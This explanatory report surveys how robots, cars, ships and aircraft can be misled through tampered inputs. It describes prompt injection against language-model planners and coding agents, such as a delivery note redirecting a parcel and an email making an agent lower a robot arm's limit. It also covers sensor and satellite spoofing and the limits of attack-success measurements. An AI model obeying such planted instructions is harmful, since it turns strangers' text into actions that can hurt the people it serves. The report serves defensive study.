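# Untrusted information feeds as a security risk for robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world

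## What information does a physically acting machine take in, and who can tamper with it?

Robots, self-driving vehicles, ships, aircraft and automated buildings act on streams of outside data, called information feeds. A feed may carry anything from a raw sensor signal or a satellite position to the words on a sign or the text of a web page. Outsiders can alter many of these feeds. When a machine acts on altered data, the resulting error is a physical movement, and many movements cannot be undone.

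Robots have become more exposed to tampering as they have developed. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey by Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), begins with the factory arms of the 1980s and 1990s, which followed fixed trajectories under hand-written rules. These arms took in very little that a stranger could falsify. Designers later used machine learning, first to aid perception and then to learn whole policies that turn sensor readings into actions. In the 2020s they began to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for planning. A robot that plans in ordinary language can take in nearly anything a stranger writes.

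### A delivery trip

A robot that delivers medicines from a pharmacy to a block of flats might get its position from GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo) and its list of closed roads from an online map service. It would also use its camera to read signs, which matter most at the end of the trip, where a notice may direct deliveries to a side door. Its planning software would look for details such as the floor or the gate in delivery notes that customers email to the pharmacy.

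Each of these inputs goes through several steps before it affects the wheels. Suppose the map service lists a bridge as closed. Software interprets that database record to mean that the robot cannot cross there. The planner then picks a detour, other software converts it into steering and speed commands, and the robot moves. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for robots that run on language models, and adds a feedback loop in which the robot observes the result of each action and passes it back to the planner, which can adjust the plan. A sign requires an extra step at the start, because software must first recognise the words in the camera image.

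After the first step, nothing in that chain checks whether the bridge is really closed. Ma and colleagues point out that the parts of a robot rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are, so a planner may act on a doubtful reading as if it were certain, and small errors grow as they go round the loop. Wording alone also doesn't show whether a command is safe. Huang and colleagues note that an order to move forward is harmless in open space but catastrophic at the edge of a cliff.

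Designs differ in how many of the steps between input and movement a person could inspect. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, with no written plan in between. Other machines use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. In the vehicles and drones studied in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the model outputs a short decision, such as to continue or to stop, and a conventional controller carries it out.

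### Who can write to each feed

The robot's inputs fall into four groups by how an outsider can reach them. They also differ in authentication, which is proof, usually cryptographic, that data came from the claimed source unaltered.

| Group | On the delivery robot | Who can write to it | Is the source normally proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signals | Satellite position, camera image, distance sensors | Anyone who can bring a signal or an object within range | Rarely |
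| Text and speech in the surroundings | Signs, labels, spoken requests | Anyone who can put up a notice or talk near the robot | Almost never |
| Shared data services | Road closures, traffic, weather | The provider, its suppliers and often the public | The provider usually, the original reporter seldom |
| Digital content that an agent retrieves | Emails, web pages, documents | Anyone who can send a message or publish a page | Sometimes the sending domain or website |

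An outsider must be nearby or use radio to interfere with a physical signal. Spoofing means sending or showing a false signal that a machine accepts as real, and jamming means drowning out a genuine signal so that the machine cannot receive it. Ships and aircraft have experienced both spoofing and jamming of satellite signals. Conventional civilian satellite signals carry no authentication, and neither do ordinary light and sound.

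An outsider can tamper with what a robot takes in just by putting written words where it will see them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gives the examples of a printed notice on a counter, a label on an appliance and a sign on a wall. In each case the owner's instruction to the robot stays unchanged, and the outsider's text comes in as part of what the robot observes.

An encrypted connection to a shared service, such as a map provider, confirms that the robot has reached the real provider, but not that the provider's information is true. If the provider accepts reports from drivers, one driver's false report of a closed bridge can reach the robot over that authenticated connection.

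*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an email into the parts that the email service generates, such as the sender's address, and the parts that the writer controls, which are the subject line and the body. An AI system that handles the email needs to treat the two differently. Outside text also reaches AI systems through less obvious sources. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs, read files and web pages, and may control a robot through its software. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), the coding agents tested on a robot arm also read update notes and the output of the arm's driver software. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) adds the robot's own memory and messages from other agents, both of which can contain text that a stranger wrote earlier.

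A cautious designer might therefore adopt the rule in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which is to trust only the developer's standing instructions and the user's own request. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a gap, since a user can paste in a stranger's text without noticing what it contains.

### False data and planted instructions

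An outsider who can write to a feed can use it in two ways. They can supply false data, which misleads a machine without giving it any instruction. They can also use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads during a task, so that the system treats them as commands.

False data can mislead the delivery robot even when every component works properly. If someone tells the map service that the bridge is closed when it is open, the robot takes a detour, which would be the correct plan if the report were true. Its goal is still to bring the medicines to the right flat, but they arrive late, or the robot ends up on a busier road than its operator would have chosen.

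Suppose the bridge is open and the map is accurate, but a delivery note contains an order for the planning software to leave the parcel at a different house. If the language model takes the order as a command, the robot's goal changes. It still locates itself correctly, avoids pedestrians and obeys the signs, but it takes the parcel to the wrong house.

Choi and colleagues formally distinguish instruction attacks from data attacks. They treat the model's output as a function of an instruction *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. The attacker can add material *A* only to *U*. An instruction attack succeeds when the output is almost the same as if *A* had been in *I*. A data attack succeeds when the output is almost the same as if *A* had been in *T*, so that the agent still performs the user's task but relies on the attacker's values. Their definition of a data attack covers forgeries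 of trusted details, such as a sender's name, but not plain lies in the body of an email.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) examines attacks that use false claims instead of commands. In its example, one web page selling air tickets orders the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, while another promises a 90% refund that the seller does not intend to pay. A filter that looks for commands may catch the order but would miss the false promise, which contains no command and looks like a true claim on the surface. Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document. Without protection, the models passed the content on to the user in 61.7% to 98.3% of cases. These were text-only research tasks on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results show that such attacks can work but provide little evidence of how often they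 would succeed against a present-day robot.

False information and planted instructions can be hard to tell apart. In one of Sun and Zhang's tests, an email falsely says that a robot arm's joint can rotate at most 40 degrees, and the agent lowers the configured limit of 320 degrees. Sun and Zhang class this as indirect prompt injection, though the attack relies largely on the false figure. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the machine would have acted rightly if the statement had been true. Lowering the limit would be sensible if the joint could turn only 40 degrees, so the remedy is to check the figure. The order to deliver elsewhere contains no fact to check, so what matters is whether the writer had any authority over the robot.

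### Why language models mix data with commands

Programmers have largely eliminated the same confusion in older software. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed commands into web forms meant for a name or an address. Programmers stopped this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text, so the database could never interpret the text as a command.

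Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, the words from a sign and the body of an email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this weakness may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Developers label the parts of the sequence, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that these labels, though useful, are not a hard security boundary. Images, video and audio can also carry instructions, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), so a robot's camera and microphone have the same problem.

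Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, calculate how reliably trusted text can be told from untrusted text inside a model. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the best possible detector working from the model's internal representation of a text misjudges its source at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations, and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the detector still errs 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions overlap in the model's deeper layers, where context has already changed the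 numbers. Their result also does not cover designs in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow, an approach that many defences for AI agents now take.

A model can internally treat a passage as its own reasoning because of the passage's style, even when the passage is labelled as the user's words. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect which label a model internally attaches to a passage, using identical text under different labels so that only the label could make a difference. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning with 85% probability under correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% when the labels marked everything as the user's words. This test covered only one conversation and one open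 model, but across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mainly worried about users manipulating chatbots directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attacks by someone other than the user and named them indirect prompt injection. It showed that an attacker could take control of a system by planting text in material the system was likely to retrieve, using Microsoft's Bing chatbot and test applications built on GPT-4 as examples. Those systems are no longer current, but the paper's distinction between passive delivery, where planted text waits on a web page, and active delivery, where the attacker sends it in an email, applies easily to a robot that passes signs and receives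 delivery notes.

### Tampering with a feed and breaking into the machine

None of this requires the attacker to break into the robot by stealing a password, installing a program or altering the AI model. Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who can show a sign to a vehicle's camera but cannot touch the vehicle or interfere with its software. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the services it uses are not malicious and work as designed. A software update that fixes a security flaw in the robot may therefore not protect it against a false report of a road closure.

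*RIPA* (2026), a set of experiments on robots that use the common ROS 2 software framework, assumes that messages between a robot's own programs are not authenticated, so false context could also enter through those messages. A tampered feed can also change what the machine stores. Once Sun and Zhang's agent has saved the 40-degree limit, the arm keeps it for every later task, even after the email is gone.

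Security engineers describe the resulting harm as a loss of integrity or availability. Integrity is protection against improper modification of data or of the actions that depend on them. Availability means that a machine can do its work when someone needs it. The delivery robot that takes the medicines to the wrong house has suffered a loss of integrity. If a false closure traps it on the pavement all afternoon, it has also lost availability, even though it has done nothing dangerous. Protecting integrity can reduce availability, because a robot that halts whenever its data look doubtful is easier to stop. Halting is usually safe for a pavement robot but not for a drone in flight.

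### What an attack success rate measures

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. Studies define that goal differently. In their image tests, Burbano and colleagues count a success when the model's text output matches the attacker's target. On emergency-landing images, one open model gave the target answer 15.5% of the time with no attack and 66.4% with a misleading sign in view, so some of the apparent successes were probably ordinary errors. Sun and Zhang generally count a success when the robot reaches an unsafe state. For attacks on the robot's configuration, they count a saved change as a success even if no arm moves.

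The number of tries matters as much. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, while the second had one. At a 1% chance per try, 392 tries produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Whether the single-try or many-try success rate is relevant depends on how often the attacker can try. A robot gives the attacker many tries if it passes the same sign every day, but not if it passes only once.

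Real attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which attacks on coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% with a hundred attempts. The gap suggests that some goals were much harder to achieve than others, even after repeated attempts.

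The person or program that judges success also introduces errors. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts failures as successes on one system and misses real successes on the other. Small samples make comparison even harder. Sun and Zhang's rates for indirect injection range from 81.8% to 90.9%, a difference of one task out of eleven. Their five trials on a real robot arm, each of a different task, included no injection.

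These attack success rates also apply only once the false signal or planted text has reached the machine. They don't measure how likely anyone is to put it there or how much damage the resulting movement would do. A 90% rate for sending a parcel to the wrong door may matter less than a 2% rate for driving into a crossing.

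## How can cameras, lidar and other sensors be deceived?

Sensors seldom directly measure the quantities a machine needs. A lidar scans its surroundings by timing laser pulses, and a pair of cameras records how far an object shifts between two pictures. Software converts these readings into distances by assuming where the signals came from. A false signal violates that assumption, but the sensor still works normally, so the machine has no fault to detect.

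### How each sensor arrives at an estimate

A camera classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", to part of an image. It learns from labelled pictures which patterns of light and colour go with each label, and it works as long as those pairings hold on the road. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the weakness to 2015 work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy on adversarial examples, which are small additions to an input that make a neural network err with high confidence. A single camera image also doesn't measure depth directly, so a flat picture of a pedestrian may produce much the same pixels as a real pedestrian.

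Lidar calculates distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between firing a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds puts the object 30 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out that a basic receiver cannot distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that arrives in the same time window. If a pulse from another source arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar records an object 15 metres away.

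A lidar fires pulses at many angles to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots (*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020). An attacker can add dots for an object that does not exist, or swamp the real echoes so that an existing object disappears from the point cloud. The second attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure range, speed and direction. It reaches further than lidar and works in darkness and bad weather, but it resolves less detail. Ultrasonic sensors use sound over short distances, mostly for parking, and an echo that takes 10 milliseconds means an obstacle is about 1.7 metres away. Both kinds of sensor are reliable only if the returning wave is a reflection of their own signal. An attacker who replays or fakes that wave can make an obstacle appear at the wrong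 distance or, with radar, appear to move at the wrong speed. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, rate the capability an attacker needs as low for cameras and ultrasonic sensors, medium for lidar and medium to high for radar.

### Stereo vision and repeated patterns

A stereo system compares pictures from two cameras that sit side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. The difference, counted in pixels, is the disparity, and the distance follows from geometry:

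depth = focal length × camera spacing ÷ disparity

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.2 metres apart. A disparity of 10 pixels then means an obstacle is 20 metres away. If the software matches a point to the wrong place in the second picture, the obstacle can seem to be 10 metres away (a disparity of 20 pixels) or 40 metres away (5 pixels).

The same disparity error affects distance estimates far more when objects are far away. An error of two pixels can make an object 20 metres away appear to be 16.7 metres away, but at 2 metres, where the disparity is 100 pixels, it shifts the estimate by only 4 centimetres. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) describes traditional stereo matching as inaccurate at long range, where disparities are small.

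To find the disparity, the software compares a patch of the left picture with candidate positions along the same line of the right picture, and picks the position where the two differ least. This works if each patch has one clearly best match, but patches of stripes or grids have several. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as *C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*), where *C* measures how poorly point *x* matches at disparity *d*, *s* is the spacing of the repeats and *n* is any whole number. In the invented example, a fence whose bars repeat every 5 pixels would match about equally well at disparities of 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels. The software would have little basis for choosing between distances of 40, 20, 13.3 and 10 metres.

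Simple visual patterns can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in all the sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models it tested. In a driving scenario, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind judged part of the vehicle in front to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough to make an obstacle seem nearer or further away.

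The team used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. It also developed defences, including a change to conventional algorithms that lets them recognise repetition and avoid selecting a wrong depth. The work shows that the weakness is widespread among stereo systems, but the university's announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the weakness would cause a vehicle to brake.

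The announcement calls the vulnerability previously overlooked, but at most its use in attacks was overlooked. Engineers have long known that repetitive patterns are ambiguous, and *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation Into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the standard difficulties of stereo matching. Repetition also doesn't always produce an error. *DepthVanish* reports that when a pattern was simply repeated inside a patch, the model estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. This result and the announced one can both be right if the effect depends on the pattern's design and on the system viewing it. Rampazzi's more important point may be that fences and other regular objects can cause the error without an attacker, which makes it an ordinary safety problem too.

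*DoubleStar* (2021) created false obstacles for two commercial stereo cameras and a popular commercial drone. The attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day, and the false obstacles appeared at distances from 0.5 to 16 metres. The machines went out of control as soon as the attack began. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) misled stereo research models with patterned vehicle surfaces.

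A second camera does not always offer protection when only one is affected. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that interfering with the cover of one camera in a commercial stereo system corrupted the combined depth estimate, even though the other camera's view was clean. The attacker has to touch the machine to do this, as in the attack Laskov (2026) describes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, which involves putting tape on lidar and camera sensors.

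### Which sensors researchers have tested

The experiments that Gupta and Passerone collect focus mainly on cameras. These experiments used printed patterns indoors and outdoors, scale models, driving simulators and recorded road data, so some of the results below come from conditions much closer to real traffic than others.

| Sensor and task | What researchers changed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
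| Camera, reading signs | Sunlight reflected onto a speed-limit sign | Read 30 km/h as 80 km/h |
| Camera, finding cars and people | Printed patterns on a car or a person | Missed the car or the person |
| Camera, finding lanes | Patterns resembling dirt on the road | Placed the lane too far left, and the car steered that way |
| Lidar, finding objects | 3D-printed shapes | Classified them as vehicles |
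| Camera and lidar combined | False lidar points that agreed with the camera image | Accepted false objects, in tests covering three ways of combining the sensors |
| Radar | Survey names spoofing, replay and interference as risks | Survey focuses on exposure, not test results |
| Ultrasonic | Survey names false proximity signals and interference as risks | Survey focuses on exposure, not test results |

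Attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors have been studied less than attacks on cameras, probably largely because a camera experiment needs only a printed pattern and a public image-recognition model. The smaller amount of research is therefore weak evidence of how hard radar and ultrasonic sensors are to deceive.

### Altered signs, from research models to cars on sale

Altered stop signs made this kind of attack famous. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used printed patches to make image-recognition models miss stop signs. Gupta and Passerone describe another experiment from that year in which a detector consistently misclassified specially printed stop signs as other objects. Journalists warned that a few stickers could confuse self-driving cars, but the experiments had tested research models, not the cars.

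In 2020 Nassi and colleagues turned to projected images. As *Ghost Attack* (2026) recounts, they projected pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings of vehicles with driver-assistance systems, which took the flat images for solid objects. (Signs whose wording a language model takes as an order are a separate problem.)

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether the sign attacks work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They recreated three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, including the 2018 patches. Because manufacturers keep their software secret, the researchers designed each pattern on two public models and hoped it would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognised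 stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, including one that recognised both. The team tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The two that always succeeded were both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns carried over to unfamiliar models. The ranking of the methods also changed. One with a reported rate of 89.8% failed in all ten of its combinations, while the 2018 method, with a reported rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

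These numbers come from limited tests, in which the cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Three runs are also few, since a method that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues counted a success when the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the right moment. They did not measure whether this affected any car's braking.

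Part of the explanation may be how cars store signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

This kind of memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to plant. Suppose a car approaches a sign over *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to register the sign, and the attack works in stretch *i* with independent probability *f*ᵢ. To hide a real sign, the attack must work in every stretch, which happens with probability *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ. To plant a false sign, it only has to work once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ). With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding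 succeeds 3.1% of the time and planting succeeds 96.9% of the time.

The calculation cuts the 2018 method's success rate at hiding signs from an average of 56.8% across distances to 6.6%, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Another method had a higher average success rate at hiding signs than at planting false ones. Under the calculation, its rate for hiding drops to 45.1% and its rate for planting rises to 87.6%.

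The multiplication treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful when the same printed pattern stays on the same sign throughout. Memory also cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that failed had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and they leave open why the car that failed was so much more vulnerable than the research models. They also did not test planted signs on the four cars, so the prediction that planted signs would work better on products rests on the calculation and on research models.

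### Lidar spoofing from the laboratory to the road

In an early attack in 2015, Petit and colleagues produced false points by relaying a lidar's own pulses back to it over a distance of about a metre. In 2017 Shin and colleagues gained more control over where the points appeared. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that by 2019 researchers had found that object-detection software made spoofing harder, because a few stray points do not look like a car. Those researchers still reported a 75% success rate for their own method.

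Lidar makers have since added features such as random pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor marks its pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. These features were meant to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also obstruct attackers. An attacker has to match the sensor's timing to insert a false object, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes random timing as an effective defence against this. The features help less against attempts to make an object vanish, which can be done by swamping the receiver without matching the sensor's pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier findings that none of these features is enough to prevent consequences as serious as missing a pedestrian.

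The best evidence on moving vehicles comes from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. In the earlier physical tests they review, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car from the roadside as it drove at 60 km/h, starting when it was 110 metres away. Their method for removing objects from the lidar's data succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they take as the braking distance at that speed. Against lidars with pulse fingerprinting, an adapted method succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

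Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, a widely used driving program. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. For safety, they ran this test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. They have therefore tested the attack at high speed and on a complete driving system, but not both together.

Machines also use lidar to locate themselves by matching scans against a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar-equipped robot's estimate of its own position over a long journey. A robot deceived this way may detect every obstacle around it and still be wrong about where it is on its route.

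### From a wrong reading to a wrong movement

Several processing steps separate a misread image from a change in a vehicle's movement. In a typical vehicle, a detector processes each frame, a tracker links detections over time, a prediction program estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path. A camera that takes 20 frames a second captures an image every 0.05 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres in that time. The tracker can carry a pedestrian's earlier position forward if the detector misses them for one frame, and it can wait for a second sighting of a phantom object before the planner reacts. Other sensors may contradict the camera, and separate braking logic may stop the car regardless of the planner's chosen path.

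These stages help most against brief, random errors, but an attack can produce lasting, consistent ones. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) used a fixed pattern on another vehicle whose appearance changed with the viewing angle. As the car under attack drew nearer, its estimate of that vehicle's position shifted by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres, always towards the car's path. The tracker received what looked like smooth, plausible motion, the vehicle's predicted path moved into the car's way, and the car braked hard for no reason. This was a single illustrative case, and the paper acknowledges that it covered a limited set of perception models, trackers and driving systems. The case does show that tracking can pass on a consistent error even when it would smooth out a random one.

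The stages that process sensor data can also fail without an attacker. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its perception system had detected her about six seconds before the collision. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, US investigators found that the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and that the prediction and planning software never produced a reasonable way to avoid her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking, which might have compensated for the software's failure.

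Whether one sensor can compensate for another's error depends on how the vehicle combines their data. According to Gupta and Passerone, systems that merge raw data or early features let a disturbance in one sensor spread into the combined picture of the surroundings. Systems that process each sensor's data separately before combining the results make disagreements easier to spot, though they may lose some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together. Vehicles also carry different sensors. The survey lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles, while Tesla's system relies on eight to eleven outside cameras and has no lidar. An attack on lidar cannot affect a car without it, but such a car has fewer kinds of sensor that could reveal an attack on its cameras.

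### Do laboratory attacks overstate the danger?

There is a good case that published success rates overstate the risk to real vehicles. Many experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, counted errors frame by frame, and did not test how the rest of the vehicle responded to the detector's output. When Wang and colleagues tested the sign attacks on real products, most of the effect disappeared. For lidar, the physical tests before 2025 involved slow or stationary targets at short range, and none used a vehicle controlled by driving software. On this view, a high success rate mainly reflects how research software behaves, and the rest of a real vehicle will usually correct the detector's mistake.

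Attacks have sometimes worked better on commercial products or in realistic conditions than earlier research suggested. One attack method had a success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar research models, but a pattern made with it disabled the stop-sign function of one car on sale every time. Sato and colleagues built a system whose lidar attacks succeeded at 60 km/h, so critics can no longer dismiss such attacks as laboratory work. A car's memory of signs it has seen protects against attacks that hide a sign, but it should help an attacker who plants a false one. Making a car brake for nothing is also easier than making it miss a pedestrian, because braking logic is designed to react quickly to an apparent obstacle. University of Florida researchers point out that unexpected hard braking can endanger the vehicles behind.

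The sceptics have a stronger case about signs than about lidar. The best test of sign attacks on commercial products found none that worked generally, whereas the most realistic lidar experiment was also among the most successful. There is little public evidence on how the vehicles with the most safeguards, such as robotaxis with cameras, lidar and radar, would respond to a sustained attack at normal speed. The commercial sign tests involved driver-assistance functions that appear to use cameras alone, and the lidar crash involved an experimental vehicle at walking pace.

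## What has false satellite positioning done to ships and aircraft?

False satellite positions already reach ships and airliners in service, whereas most attacks on car sensors have happened only on test tracks. They often affect hundreds of ships or aircraft at a time, because one source of interference affects every receiver within range.

### How a receiver finds its position

A GNSS receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. A timing error of one microsecond shifts that distance by 300 metres, and few receivers contain a clock that good. They treat the clock's error as one more unknown:

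ρᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *cb*

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite *i*, **s**ᵢ is that satellite's position, **x** is the receiver's position in three dimensions, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. Signals from four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns. Solving them gives the receiver's position and the exact time, and other equipment on board uses both.

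The equations hold only if each signal came straight from its satellite. A spoofer imitates all the satellites from a single antenna, as the engineer Todd Humphreys explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Two ships at different distances from that antenna receive the same false signals, with the same timing differences between the signals. The extra delay in reaching the farther ship is the same for every signal, so it goes into *b*, and both ships calculate the same false position.

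Civil satellite signals follow a public specification so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but an attacker can use the same specification to imitate, or spoof, the signals. For years this seemed an acceptable risk. In 2007 spoofing was still considered too difficult for a layman, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026), and a year later Humphreys built the first publicly recognised GPS spoofer. By then, equipment all over the world used the unauthenticated signal. Some newer satellite messages carry signatures, but these help only receivers that can check them.

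The signals are also extremely weak when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to overpower. A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, which the crew can see, but a spoofed receiver keeps giving positions and the screen may look normal. According to a conference paper published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, spoofing frequently has a greater effect on flight safety than jamming.

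False satellite signals can make an autopilot steer off course. Suppose it is holding a ship on a line due north while false signals slowly move the calculated position 500 metres east. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error, so the ship ends up 500 metres west of its line while the chart display shows it exactly on course. Humphreys's group demonstrated this kind of deception on a superyacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, which they subtly drew a mile off course.

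### Measuring the interference at sea

International rules require larger ships and all passenger ships to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course. The position comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship sends a false position to everyone nearby and to the companies that record AIS broadcasts.

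Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched those broadcasts for movements that no ship could make. Their main data came from a commercial network of satellites and ground stations and covered more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They predicted each vessel's next position by assuming it kept its speed and heading. They counted a report as anomalous if it was more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode began when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were anomalous, and ended after two hours without anomalies.

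A faulty transponder or a captain who falsifies the ship's broadcasts could produce such an episode, but either would affect only one ship. The researchers therefore drew a line for each episode from the ship's last normal position before it to the first normal position after it. They marked a zone where the lines of several ships repeatedly crossed close together.

The analysis identified 31 zones of possible spoofing and 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. The researchers consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of the zones and only suggestive in the other nine, most of which lie on inland rivers in China and Russia. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to the same small area by Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. The positioning equations give this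 result when many receivers pick up the same false signals. These jumps coincided with escalations in the Gaza war, and the ships were probably caught in interference meant for drones or missiles.

Several checks support the conclusion that the zones are real. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method never flagged more than 1% of vessels. All 31 zones still appeared when the researchers changed the 5-kilometre threshold to values between 2 and 10 kilometres. The typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states, too mixed a group to have agreed to falsify their broadcasts together.

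The grading of the zones is less reliable than their detection. Thirteen of the 22 strong zones count as corroborated, but for some of them the corroboration is an earlier report of spoofing in the same region, and the team members who graded the zones were not blinded. The number of ships affected is also very uncertain. In the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships made synchronised jumps on 31 December 2024, the strict criteria give 13 affected vessels and the loose ones 1,196. Public American data also show the event, with counts of 10 and 634, so it is well supported, but its estimated size depends mostly on the criteria.

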